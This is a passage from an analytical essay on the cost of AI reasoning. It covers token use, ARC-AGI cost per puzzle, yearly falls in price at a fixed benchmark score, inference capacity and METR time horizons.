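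Telling the model whether it was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so the average of 12 is too high for anyone who can't check the answers. On FrontierMath, the gain was almost the same in both conditions (11.9 and 11.4 points).

Counting every submission probably narrows the gap between generations on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. Newer models tended to gain less from resubmitting on these benchmarks because they were more often right the first time.

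However, giving each model one long run may widen the gap. McFadyen and colleagues also calculated scores with each model's budget split equally among ten separate runs, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 42% to 61% at the same total budget. On FrontierMath it rose by only 3 points, and the three newest models did worse with a split budget. The benefit of splitting tended to be larger for older models on all five benchmarks. As in the equal-cost trials with GPT-4o, a fair comparison would let each model use its budget in the way that works best for it.

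### From GPT-4o to reasoning models

The main study includes only reasoning models, so it measures progress since the jump, not the jump itself. An earlier AISI comparison on the same 32-step cybersecurity exercise covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, including GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%.

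That is strong evidence that using more tokens doesn't explain the whole gain, at least on long tasks like this one. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training, because Anthropic had eighteen months between the two models to improve everything else about them, including how well they use tools.

### Token counts for later models

Nobody has yet repeated the AISI study with the models of late 2026, but the scattered token counts available give little evidence that the best models are simply the ones that use the most tokens. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests financial research, GPT-6.1 Terra came second to GPT-6.1 Sol while using half as many tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used about 2.7 times as many tokens as Sol and scored less than half as high. Ruiloba Portilla had also found that scores differed widely between models at the same number of tokens, and that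 newer models tended to score higher.

Comparing successive models from one company is more informative. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break a large problem into smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 60,900 tokens per problem, 42% fewer than the 105,100 used by its predecessor, Sonnet 5. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as more token-efficient than its earlier models, and reports that it beat other leading models on the programming test FrontierCode even at medium effort. The media company Every found that Fable 5.1 used less than half as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 in its Slack assistant, with comparable results. That finding comes from one company's everyday use, so it's suggestive at best.

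OpenAI's September 2026 release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Astra's higher score can't come from running longer, but time is a poor substitute for a token count. In DecompGym, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.47 across eleven models. The announcement's main tables also give each model's best score at any effort setting, which hides differences in token use.

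Lower token use doesn't always mean better technology, either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and Leiphone's *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* puts Astra's gain at 6.2 points with 22% fewer tokens. In *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026), the blogger micjm thinks OpenAI tuned the models to save money. In head-to-head trials on real work, both reasoned unusually little compared with their opponents, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had reasoned a typical amount. A developer can cut tokens by stopping a model earlier on the same curve of score against tokens, and a single score with a single token count isn't enough to distinguish that from a better curve.

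Even a proper curve of performance against tokens can mislead a buyer, because token prices differ between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on programming tasks and scored 2 points higher. But each Astra token costs 2.5 times as much, so the total cost was about the same and Astra was barely more efficient per dollar.

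## One benchmark followed by cost per task

Cost per task in dollars reflects both how many tokens a model uses and the price of each token. Published results for the ARC-AGI family of tests have included this figure since late 2024. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

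François Chollet designed the puzzles to resist memorization. Two people who tried one private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), whereas GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The ARC Prize foundation runs the tests and keeps a "semi-private" set of 100 unpublished puzzles for testing commercial models. The ARC-AGI-1 scores below come from that set unless noted.

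### The record in 2024

Reasoning at first made only a modest difference when models gave one answer per puzzle. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o1-preview scored 18% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, scored 14%.

Three months earlier, a non-reasoning model had done much better with a lot of sampling. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt (2024) had GPT-4o write about 5,000 short programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the hidden rule. He ran them on the puzzle's worked examples, picked the 12 most promising failures, and had GPT-4o write about 3,000 corrected versions. He then submitted up to three answers, chosen by a vote among the programs that reproduced every example. This method solved 50% (±5 points) of a sample of 100 public puzzles, compared with 37% without the corrections. Each doubling of the number of programs added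 about 3 points, or 10 points per tenfold increase.

Greenblatt put the API bill for the whole project at around $40,000. He didn't publish a cost per puzzle, but the final runs covered 200 puzzles, so they cost at most about $200 per puzzle, and probably much less, because the bill also included his trial runs.

| System | Reasoning model? | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, about 8,000 programs (June 2024) | No | 50% (public puzzles) | at most $200 |
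| o1 (December 2024) | Yes | 25–32% | under $3 at its low setting |
| o3 preview, 6 samples (December 2024) | Yes | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples (December 2024) | Yes | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The o1 cost is inferred from Ord's comparison of o1's compute with o3's. The o3 costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize has since recalculated them.

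GPT-4o with thousands of attempts therefore outscored o1, though it took six days of Greenblatt's work on prompts and tools and probably cost much more. A smaller version of the method, with 2,048 programs per puzzle, scored 43% on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. Another entrant then took first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a different search method, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. Heavy sampling could replace reasoning training on these puzzles up to a score of about 50%. ARC Prize notes that a search with no AI can also solve at least half of them, but that beating the whole benchmark that way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

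Sampling looks much worse above that level. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about 2 million programs per puzzle to reach 70%, 260 times as many as he used. If his original run cost $20 a puzzle, a tenth of the upper limit, reaching 70% would cost more than $5,000 a puzzle. The o3 preview scored 83% on the public puzzles with six samples. The estimate for GPT-4o is a long extrapolation, and Greenblatt calls one of its assumptions dubious, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the estimate were far off.

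Some of that gap may come from training on the puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC's public training set, while Greenblatt used GPT-4o without further training. He thought it 70% likely that three top engineers with $10 million and a year could train GPT-4o to match typical paid test-takers for under $100 a puzzle.

The o3 preview's high setting also relied mostly on repeated sampling. Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 1,024 used about 57 million tokens per puzzle, multiplied the cost by about 170, and raised the score by 12 points.

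### Ord's five years

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord objected to reading these results as a huge advance from o1 to o3. ARC Prize had plotted both models' scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, but the chart never showed the two models at the same cost. The o3 preview's low setting used more than 10 times the compute of o1's low setting, and its high setting used more than 1,000 times as much. Ord thought o3 was probably better for the money, but the chart was only weak evidence of this, and the training on ARC puzzles made the comparison worse.

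Ord calculated that a thousandfold cost gap would take five years to close if costs kept falling fourfold a year. His best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% in less than six years for the price of a human, which he put at $3 a puzzle and ARC Prize put at about $5.

The same chart gave some reason to think costs might fall faster. By Ord's reading, the full version of o1 reached a given score at roughly a third of the preview's cost, and the two releases were about three months apart. At that pace, costs would fall about 80-fold in a year. One pair of models is weak evidence for a trend, but it came from the benchmark in question, whereas the fourfold rate came from estimates of progress in training.

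### What the same score cost later

The programmer Simon Willison quotes ARC Prize's December 2025 announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro had set a record on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. That was still more than a person would charge. By the end of July 2026, the cost of a similar score had dropped to a small fraction of a person's. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% at two cents a puzzle.

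| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | Fall in cost since o3 preview | Time taken | Time at Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, high setting | 87.5% | $4,560 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390× | 1.0 years | 4.3 years |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 228,000× | 1.6 years | 8.9 years |

Ord forecast that the cost per task would fall below $3 in under six years. It did so within about eighteen months, and DeepSeek's model may not have been the first to get there. Over the whole period, the cost of beating the o3 preview fell about 2,000-fold a year.

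That rate depends heavily on an expensive starting point. The preview's high setting cost over $4,500 a puzzle and scored 12 points more than its low setting, which cost $26. Measured from the low setting, the fall to two cents is 1,300-fold, or about 86-fold a year, though the two-cent figure is rounded and the annual rate could be anywhere from about 75-fold to 100-fold. These figures still understate the fall in the cost of scoring 76%, since DeepSeek's model scored 13 points higher.

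The starting price is an estimate, because OpenAI never sold the preview. According to Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the low setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in December 2024, which works out to $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize now uses $80, the price of the later o3-pro. Even at a tenth of that price, the cost of the high score would have fallen about 500-fold a year.

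The o3 preview's score at its high setting came between 12 and 19 months early, not five years. Ord's comparison implies that this setting had to become 1,000 times cheaper to match the cost of o1's low setting, about $4.56 a puzzle. The price was still above that in December 2025 and far below it by July 2026. The o3 preview's low setting needed only about a tenfold price drop, which takes six months at a rate of 86-fold a year.

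Ord was right that three months of work hadn't made an 88% score available at o1's price. He also warned that treating the score as three months of progress would lead people to overestimate what came next. On this benchmark, underestimating was the larger error, because his fourfold rate was far too slow.

### The harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2

In 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, and the average test-taker scored 60%. The Decoder reported that o3 scored under 3% when OpenAI released it that April.

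By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle. A system from the company Poetiq, which has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers, scored 54% at $30 a puzzle. Eight months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04 a puzzle, which is 1/55 of the cost of Opus 4.5 and less than 1/700 of that of Poetiq's system.

DeepSeek's model also gained more from longer thinking on the harder set. Raising its effort setting from low to maximum added 15 points on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5 on ARC-AGI-1, where it already scored 84% at low effort.

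The best scores have kept rising too. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list that gives scores but not costs, shows that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from June onward scored 98.5%, so that test no longer distinguishes the leading models from each other.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goals. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number a typical person takes. The best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% in July.

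In September, GPT-6 Astra raised it to 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize also tested an adapted setup, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of each full run, rounded here to the nearest $100:

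| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

On the standard setup, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by 46%. Higher scores usually cost more, but here the extra reasoning about each move probably helped the model work out the game sooner and finish it in fewer moves.

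Astra's score depended more on the setup than on reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the adapted setup than with maximum effort on the standard one. The article also objects to a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard setup. On that setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for two months.

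Sol could do much better with different software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6's scores with no change to the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanics as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan moves. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. The older model could therefore have achieved much of September's apparent jump between generations, at least on games that its users could study in advance.

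GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup in November. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

People are still much cheaper on these games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $18 per completed game. At that rate, the $18,800 spent on Astra's run would pay for more than 1,000 completed games, far more than the benchmark contains. Cheap general models haven't caught up with Astra. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model that scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October scored only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026 looks a lot like ARC-AGI-1 did when the o3 preview came out, with a very high score achieved at a price no ordinary buyer would pay.

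### Puzzles that developers can train for

These prices fell while many teams were working specifically on ARC puzzles, and the available results don't show how much of the decline came from that work rather than from general progress. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. It may have been trained less on the puzzles, but its settings also differed, so we can't tell from the drop in scores how much that training had helped the preview.

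Specialized systems were cheap from the start. When the o3 preview appeared, ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could already score 81% on a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Part of the later fall in price therefore reflects general-purpose models learning to do what specialized systems could already do cheaply. The same may be happening on the newer tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in a year, and that another entry scored 73% on ARC-AGI-3. All the winning systems can run offline.

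Newer models do not always score higher on these puzzles. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026, lower than o1's score from almost two years earlier. Differences in size and purpose could explain the gap, as could a lack of training on this kind of puzzle.

One benchmark is enough to show that the cost of a reasoning model's best scores can fall much faster than fourfold a year, but not to establish a normal rate. Costs are likely to fall unusually fast on ARC-AGI because it offers developers prize money, public training puzzles and answers that a program can check. They have probably fallen more slowly on work that offers none of these.

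## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

Tests of science, mathematics and programming give a more typical rate than ARC-AGI. The method is to choose a score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price. The slope gives the factor by which the price falls each year.

In 2025, Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using price per token. The original GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, and these were the cheapest models that could match it:

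| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year based on only the first and last prices. Epoch AI's line, fitted to all six prices, gives 40-fold a year. Across the other benchmarks and scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and the fastest falls came in the most recent year of data.

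GPT-4's score is also a low threshold, since random guessing gets 25% on GPQA. None of the models that set a new lowest price in the study was a reasoning model.

### When tokens get cheaper and answers don't

An answer can cost more even when the price per token falls. Suppose an old model charges $10 per million tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, so an answer costs one cent. If a new reasoning model charges $2 per million tokens but writes 20,000 per answer, an answer costs four cents.

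Actual costs diverge from list prices in the same way. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more to run, which implies that it used about seven times as many tokens.

Cost can also fall more slowly than token use. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about a ninth of the tokens, but Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, calculated that the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have become nearly three times as expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

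Denain acknowledges in a footnote that Epoch AI's 2025 price study isn't ideal evidence because it doesn't account for reasoning models or for tasks where longer outputs are worth having. He adds that the study is probably unusually vulnerable to distortion from models trained on the test questions or something close to them.

### Pricing the whole benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the problem by pricing complete benchmark runs. They took the cheapest provider's token prices for each model from archived Artificial Analysis pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied those prices by Epoch AI's token counts for each model on GPQA Diamond, mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They added a data point whenever a model's price changed, which gave them 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA but only 21 for 19 models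 on SWE-bench.

They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time in years

β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the price when the score stays the same. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means that the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

Their main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The remaining models are called "frontier" models below, and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

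| Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (0.7–32) |
| All models | 3.8× | 7.0× | 1.6× |
| Frontier models with open weights | 4.6× | 4.7× | – |
| The same, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× | – |
| All models with open weights | 1.2× | 2.7× | – |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first row as the price falling by a factor of five to ten each year. The SWE-bench interval is wide enough to include a rising price.

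These rates are well below most of those in Epoch AI's 2025 study. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they left out 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch AI, they found that the price fell faster for higher scores, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

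To estimate how much of the fall came from better technology, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. They then removed the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year. That left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and model design. Any price reduction from reasoning training would be part of that threefold fall.

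On mock AIME, prices fell 2.5 times as fast for all frontier models as for the open ones. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this gap to shrinking profit margins. Part of the gap could also be technical, because companies such as OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to do mathematics that open developers had not yet matched.

Ord's assumption that prices fall fourfold a year looks about right here, since the frontier open models got about 4.6 times cheaper a year, though it was far too slow for ARC-AGI.

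### Progress at a fixed price

Gundlach and colleagues also measured how fast scores rise at a fixed price. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of frontier models' scores rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at a fixed price. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the progress therefore coincided with higher spending.

The other two benchmarks gave a different result. From the same starting point, a year of progress brings the mock AIME score to 93% without a price limit and 90% with one. On SWE-bench, the figures are 75% and 71%.

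The AIME result can be reconciled with Ord's finding that longer thinking accounted for 92% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the same kind of test. Ord compared a new model with its immediate predecessor, while the AIME trend covers nineteen months, long enough for cheap reasoning models to match the scores of more expensive ones. In one example, a model that cost $0.10 to run on mock AIME did about as well as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. Spending seems to have mattered a great deal for the first models to reach a score, and much less for the trend over a year or two.

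The GPQA result is less certain than it looks. When Gundlach and colleagues used only the seven record-setting models, controlling for price did not change the trend. But seven models are too few to show whether price affects the trend, particularly if the newer ones were also more expensive.

### Epoch AI's follow-up

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI study published in September 2026, counts the full cost of answering a question. Roodman found that the cost of a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games, according to the summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

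The price falls fastest when a score is first reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

In their main example, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. (They call the model o3, but the release date is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times cheaper.

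### Why it gets cheaper

Denain attributes the fall in price to cheaper tokens and fewer tokens. Tokens get cheaper mainly because better training lets a small model do what used to take a large one. One important method is distilling a leading model's reasoning into a much smaller model. Many recent open models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, these models offered the best value among open models at moderate and high scores.

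Companies have also learned to serve models more efficiently. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model generate them one at a time. Sparse attention lets a model skip much of the earlier text when it computes the next token. Other methods save memory, so one chip can process more texts at once. New chips add a smaller improvement.

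Models use fewer tokens when developers train them to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models can also do more reasoning while computing a single token, so they can solve some problems with a much shorter chain of thought.

Distillation and concise reasoning matter most for the early reasoning models, because both reduce the long reasoning that made those models expensive. A developer can take a model that thinks for a long time, find which reasoning leads to right answers, and train a cheaper model to reach those answers directly. Spending on long chains of thought in one year can therefore help make them unnecessary in the next.

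Denain doubts that this can continue indefinitely. Below a certain size, a model probably can't act as a capable general agent, however well its developer distills it.

### How long a thirtyfold premium lasts

At full length, the first reasoning models used about 30 times as many tokens as their predecessors. If the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of r each year, a 30-fold premium disappears after ln(30)/ln(r) years.

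| Yearly fall in price | Time to remove a 30-fold premium |
|---|---|
| 4× (Ord's assumption) | 2.5 years |
| 5× (low end, Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 years |
| 10× (high end, Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 years |
| 13× (Roodman) | 1.3 years |

The price of a newly reached score falls faster than average, so the premium may last even less time. If the rate of decline slows steadily from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold a year over two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures roughly suggest, the first thirtyfold fall takes about 11 months.

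These faster rates also shrink the earlier estimates of how far ahead of trend the reasoning models were. At Ord's rate, o3's threefold saving in tokens put it about six months ahead. At tenfold a year, the trend would produce the same saving in about six months, and o3 came out four months after o1, so it was only about two months ahead.

The calculation compares the price of the new score with the old model's price at release. The old score also gets cheaper, so a buyer choosing between the two on a given day may still see a large price gap. That gap closes only if the price of the higher score falls faster, as it did on GPQA.

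### Whether the fall sped up after o1

Price records make it possible to test what reasoning training contributed. If it only let companies buy higher scores with more tokens, it would not have affected the price of scores that older models could already reach, so that price should have kept falling at its old rate after September 2024. If reasoning training also got more performance out of each dollar, the price should have fallen faster.

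There is little sign that prices began falling faster when o1 appeared. Roodman and Bye report coarser evidence that prices were already falling at a similar rate from November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. In Epoch AI's earlier study, the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA had fallen about 290-fold by May 2024, four months before o1, and then hardly changed for the rest of the year.

The best evidence that prices are falling faster comes from an August 2026 blog post, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*. It used Artificial Analysis's measurements of cost per task and found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was accelerating. But by then, nearly two years after o1, many other things had changed, including how well small models could imitate large ones.

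Gundlach and colleagues and Roodman both found that prices fell faster in mathematics than on the other tests they used. Reasoning training could explain this, because it helped more in mathematics than almost anywhere else, but cheap models were already catching up sooner in mathematics before o1. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a model costing less than 30 cents per million tokens matched GPT-4 Turbo on competition mathematics by July 2024, but none did so on GPQA until December.

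The test isn't very sensitive. If the price falls 13-fold a year, a threefold saving in tokens equals only five months of ordinary progress. A single improvement like that would be almost impossible to detect when the yearly rate is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. But the records are evidence against a sudden hundredfold improvement in late 2024, at least for scores that older models could already reach.

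For higher scores, there is no price from before reasoning models to compare with. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o by more than GPT-4o could make up by voting among many answers. The price of a 75% score is first available with reasoning models, and it then falls about 80-fold a year, so it makes little sense to ask whether the fall sped up. A steady rate across all scores is also compatible with reasoning training having helped, because a trend this steep continues only if new improvements keep coming, and reasoning training may have been one of them.

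### The cheapest model and the typical one

These studies track the cheapest model at a given level of performance, but prices across most of the market have moved differently. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's quality from its benchmark scores. When Zhu followed the same model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, the token price fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. At constant quality, it fell by about half each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped.

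Zhu's index shows that tasks aren't getting cheaper, but Roodman found a 13-fold yearly fall in price. The results most likely differ because Zhu's index covers models in general, while Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this explanation. Among open models, they found that the price of a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year on the frontier and only 1.2-fold when they included every model, a decline they couldn't distinguish from zero.

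The frontier better shows what the technology can do at a given price, since nobody has to buy a model that is both worse and more expensive than another. However, it somewhat overstates how fast prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues' main sample includes a model only if no earlier model had beaten it on both price and performance, which excludes much of the evidence of stagnation. Using the frontier also assumes that buyers can tell which cheap model will do the job and are willing to switch every few months.

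### Prices, costs and benchmark scores

A company can cut its prices without cutting its costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr argues that investors have paid for part of the price decline by covering AI companies' losses, and that the price curve would look much flatter with those losses added. Some of the decline surely comes from these subsidies. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop among closed models with mid-range GPQA scores but not among open models, which looks more like a result of competition than of better technology.

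But subsidies can't easily explain a fall that continues for years. A company can cut its prices fourfold by going from charging twice its costs to charging half of them, but only once. To keep prices falling 13-fold a year without any technical progress, a company that started by selling at cost would have to charge a thirteenth of its costs after one year and less than a hundredth after two. The open-weight models also got cheaper, and the companies that host them have less reason to sell at a loss.

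Benchmark fitting is a more serious problem. A small model may match a large one on a public test because its developer trained it on similar questions, and then do much worse on unfamiliar work. Denain thinks distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured price fall may not carry over to real use. When Zhu left out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original 0.73. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong rate of price decline, because the rate also depends on how far apart the models are.

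Even an accurate benchmark score leaves out part of the cost of doing work. Another commenter, Mira, points out that a company using AI in production also pays for retries, software that checks the output and a person to approve it. Mira expects the full cost of a finished, checkable piece of work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems likely because human time isn't getting cheaper, although better models need less checking.

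The decline doesn't help a buyer who always wants the best score available. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model on each of their benchmarks rose by 3 to 18 times a year. In their hypothetical example, inference gets ten times cheaper but one more point on the test takes a hundred times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Ord's claim that reasoning gains carry a lasting cost is right for this buyer, who keeps paying new premiums as old ones disappear.

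### The supply of inference

A lower price doesn't by itself mean everyone can use long reasoning at once, because hardware is limited. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated for Epoch AI in November 2026 how much more work the world's AI chips could do for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. Raw computing capacity, measured in the low-precision arithmetic that models commonly run on, grew 2.6-fold over the same year.

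The two figures differ because raw computing speed often isn't what limits a model. The index behind the estimate, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A model that generates one token at a time spends much of its time moving data, so better memory and faster links can help more than faster arithmetic. For each unit of raw computing capacity, the chips could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

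Much of this growth came from companies buying more chips, so it is an increase in quantity rather than a fall in cost. If every user switched to answers with 30 times as many tokens, it would take 2.2 years to supply them at a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year. With a further threefold yearly gain from algorithms, it would take about 1.3 years.

The number of tokens that installed chips can produce is much less certain than its growth. In an earlier 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the chips in place at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a large open model, depending on how much text each request included. This forty-fold range makes it hard to predict when demand for long reasoning would exceed supply. In a shortage, providers would have little reason to keep cutting prices, even if their own costs continued to fall.

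## Agents on long tasks, priced against people

A natural way to judge an agent's cost is to compare it with what a person would charge for the same job. METR's best-known measure of agents rates tasks by how long they take people. Combined with cost data, it can show whether newer agents do longer jobs for the same fraction of what a person would charge, or for a growing fraction.

### The time horizon

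METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person a time t, the model's chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A larger β means success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

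According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5 reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. GPT-5's two figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives it a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. A model can therefore sometimes succeed at tasks much longer than its horizon, which matters for working out costs.

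An agent with a longer horizon will use more tokens per task even if it's no less efficient. A program that takes a person eight hours to write usually has more code than one that takes an hour, so the agent has to write more, read more files and run more tests. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to help models fit more of these steps into the computation of a single token.

Costs can also grow faster than the number of steps if the agent re-reads its history at each step, as Dong and Shigida saw on one Codeforces problem. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 320 million over 800. Caching and summarising avoid most of that cost, but an agent that handles its history badly could still become poor value on long jobs.

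### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord made the first detailed attempt to compare these costs with human wages. He estimated that over seven years, the parameter count of leading models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Researchers had also made models far more efficient, so the net effect on cost wasn't obvious.

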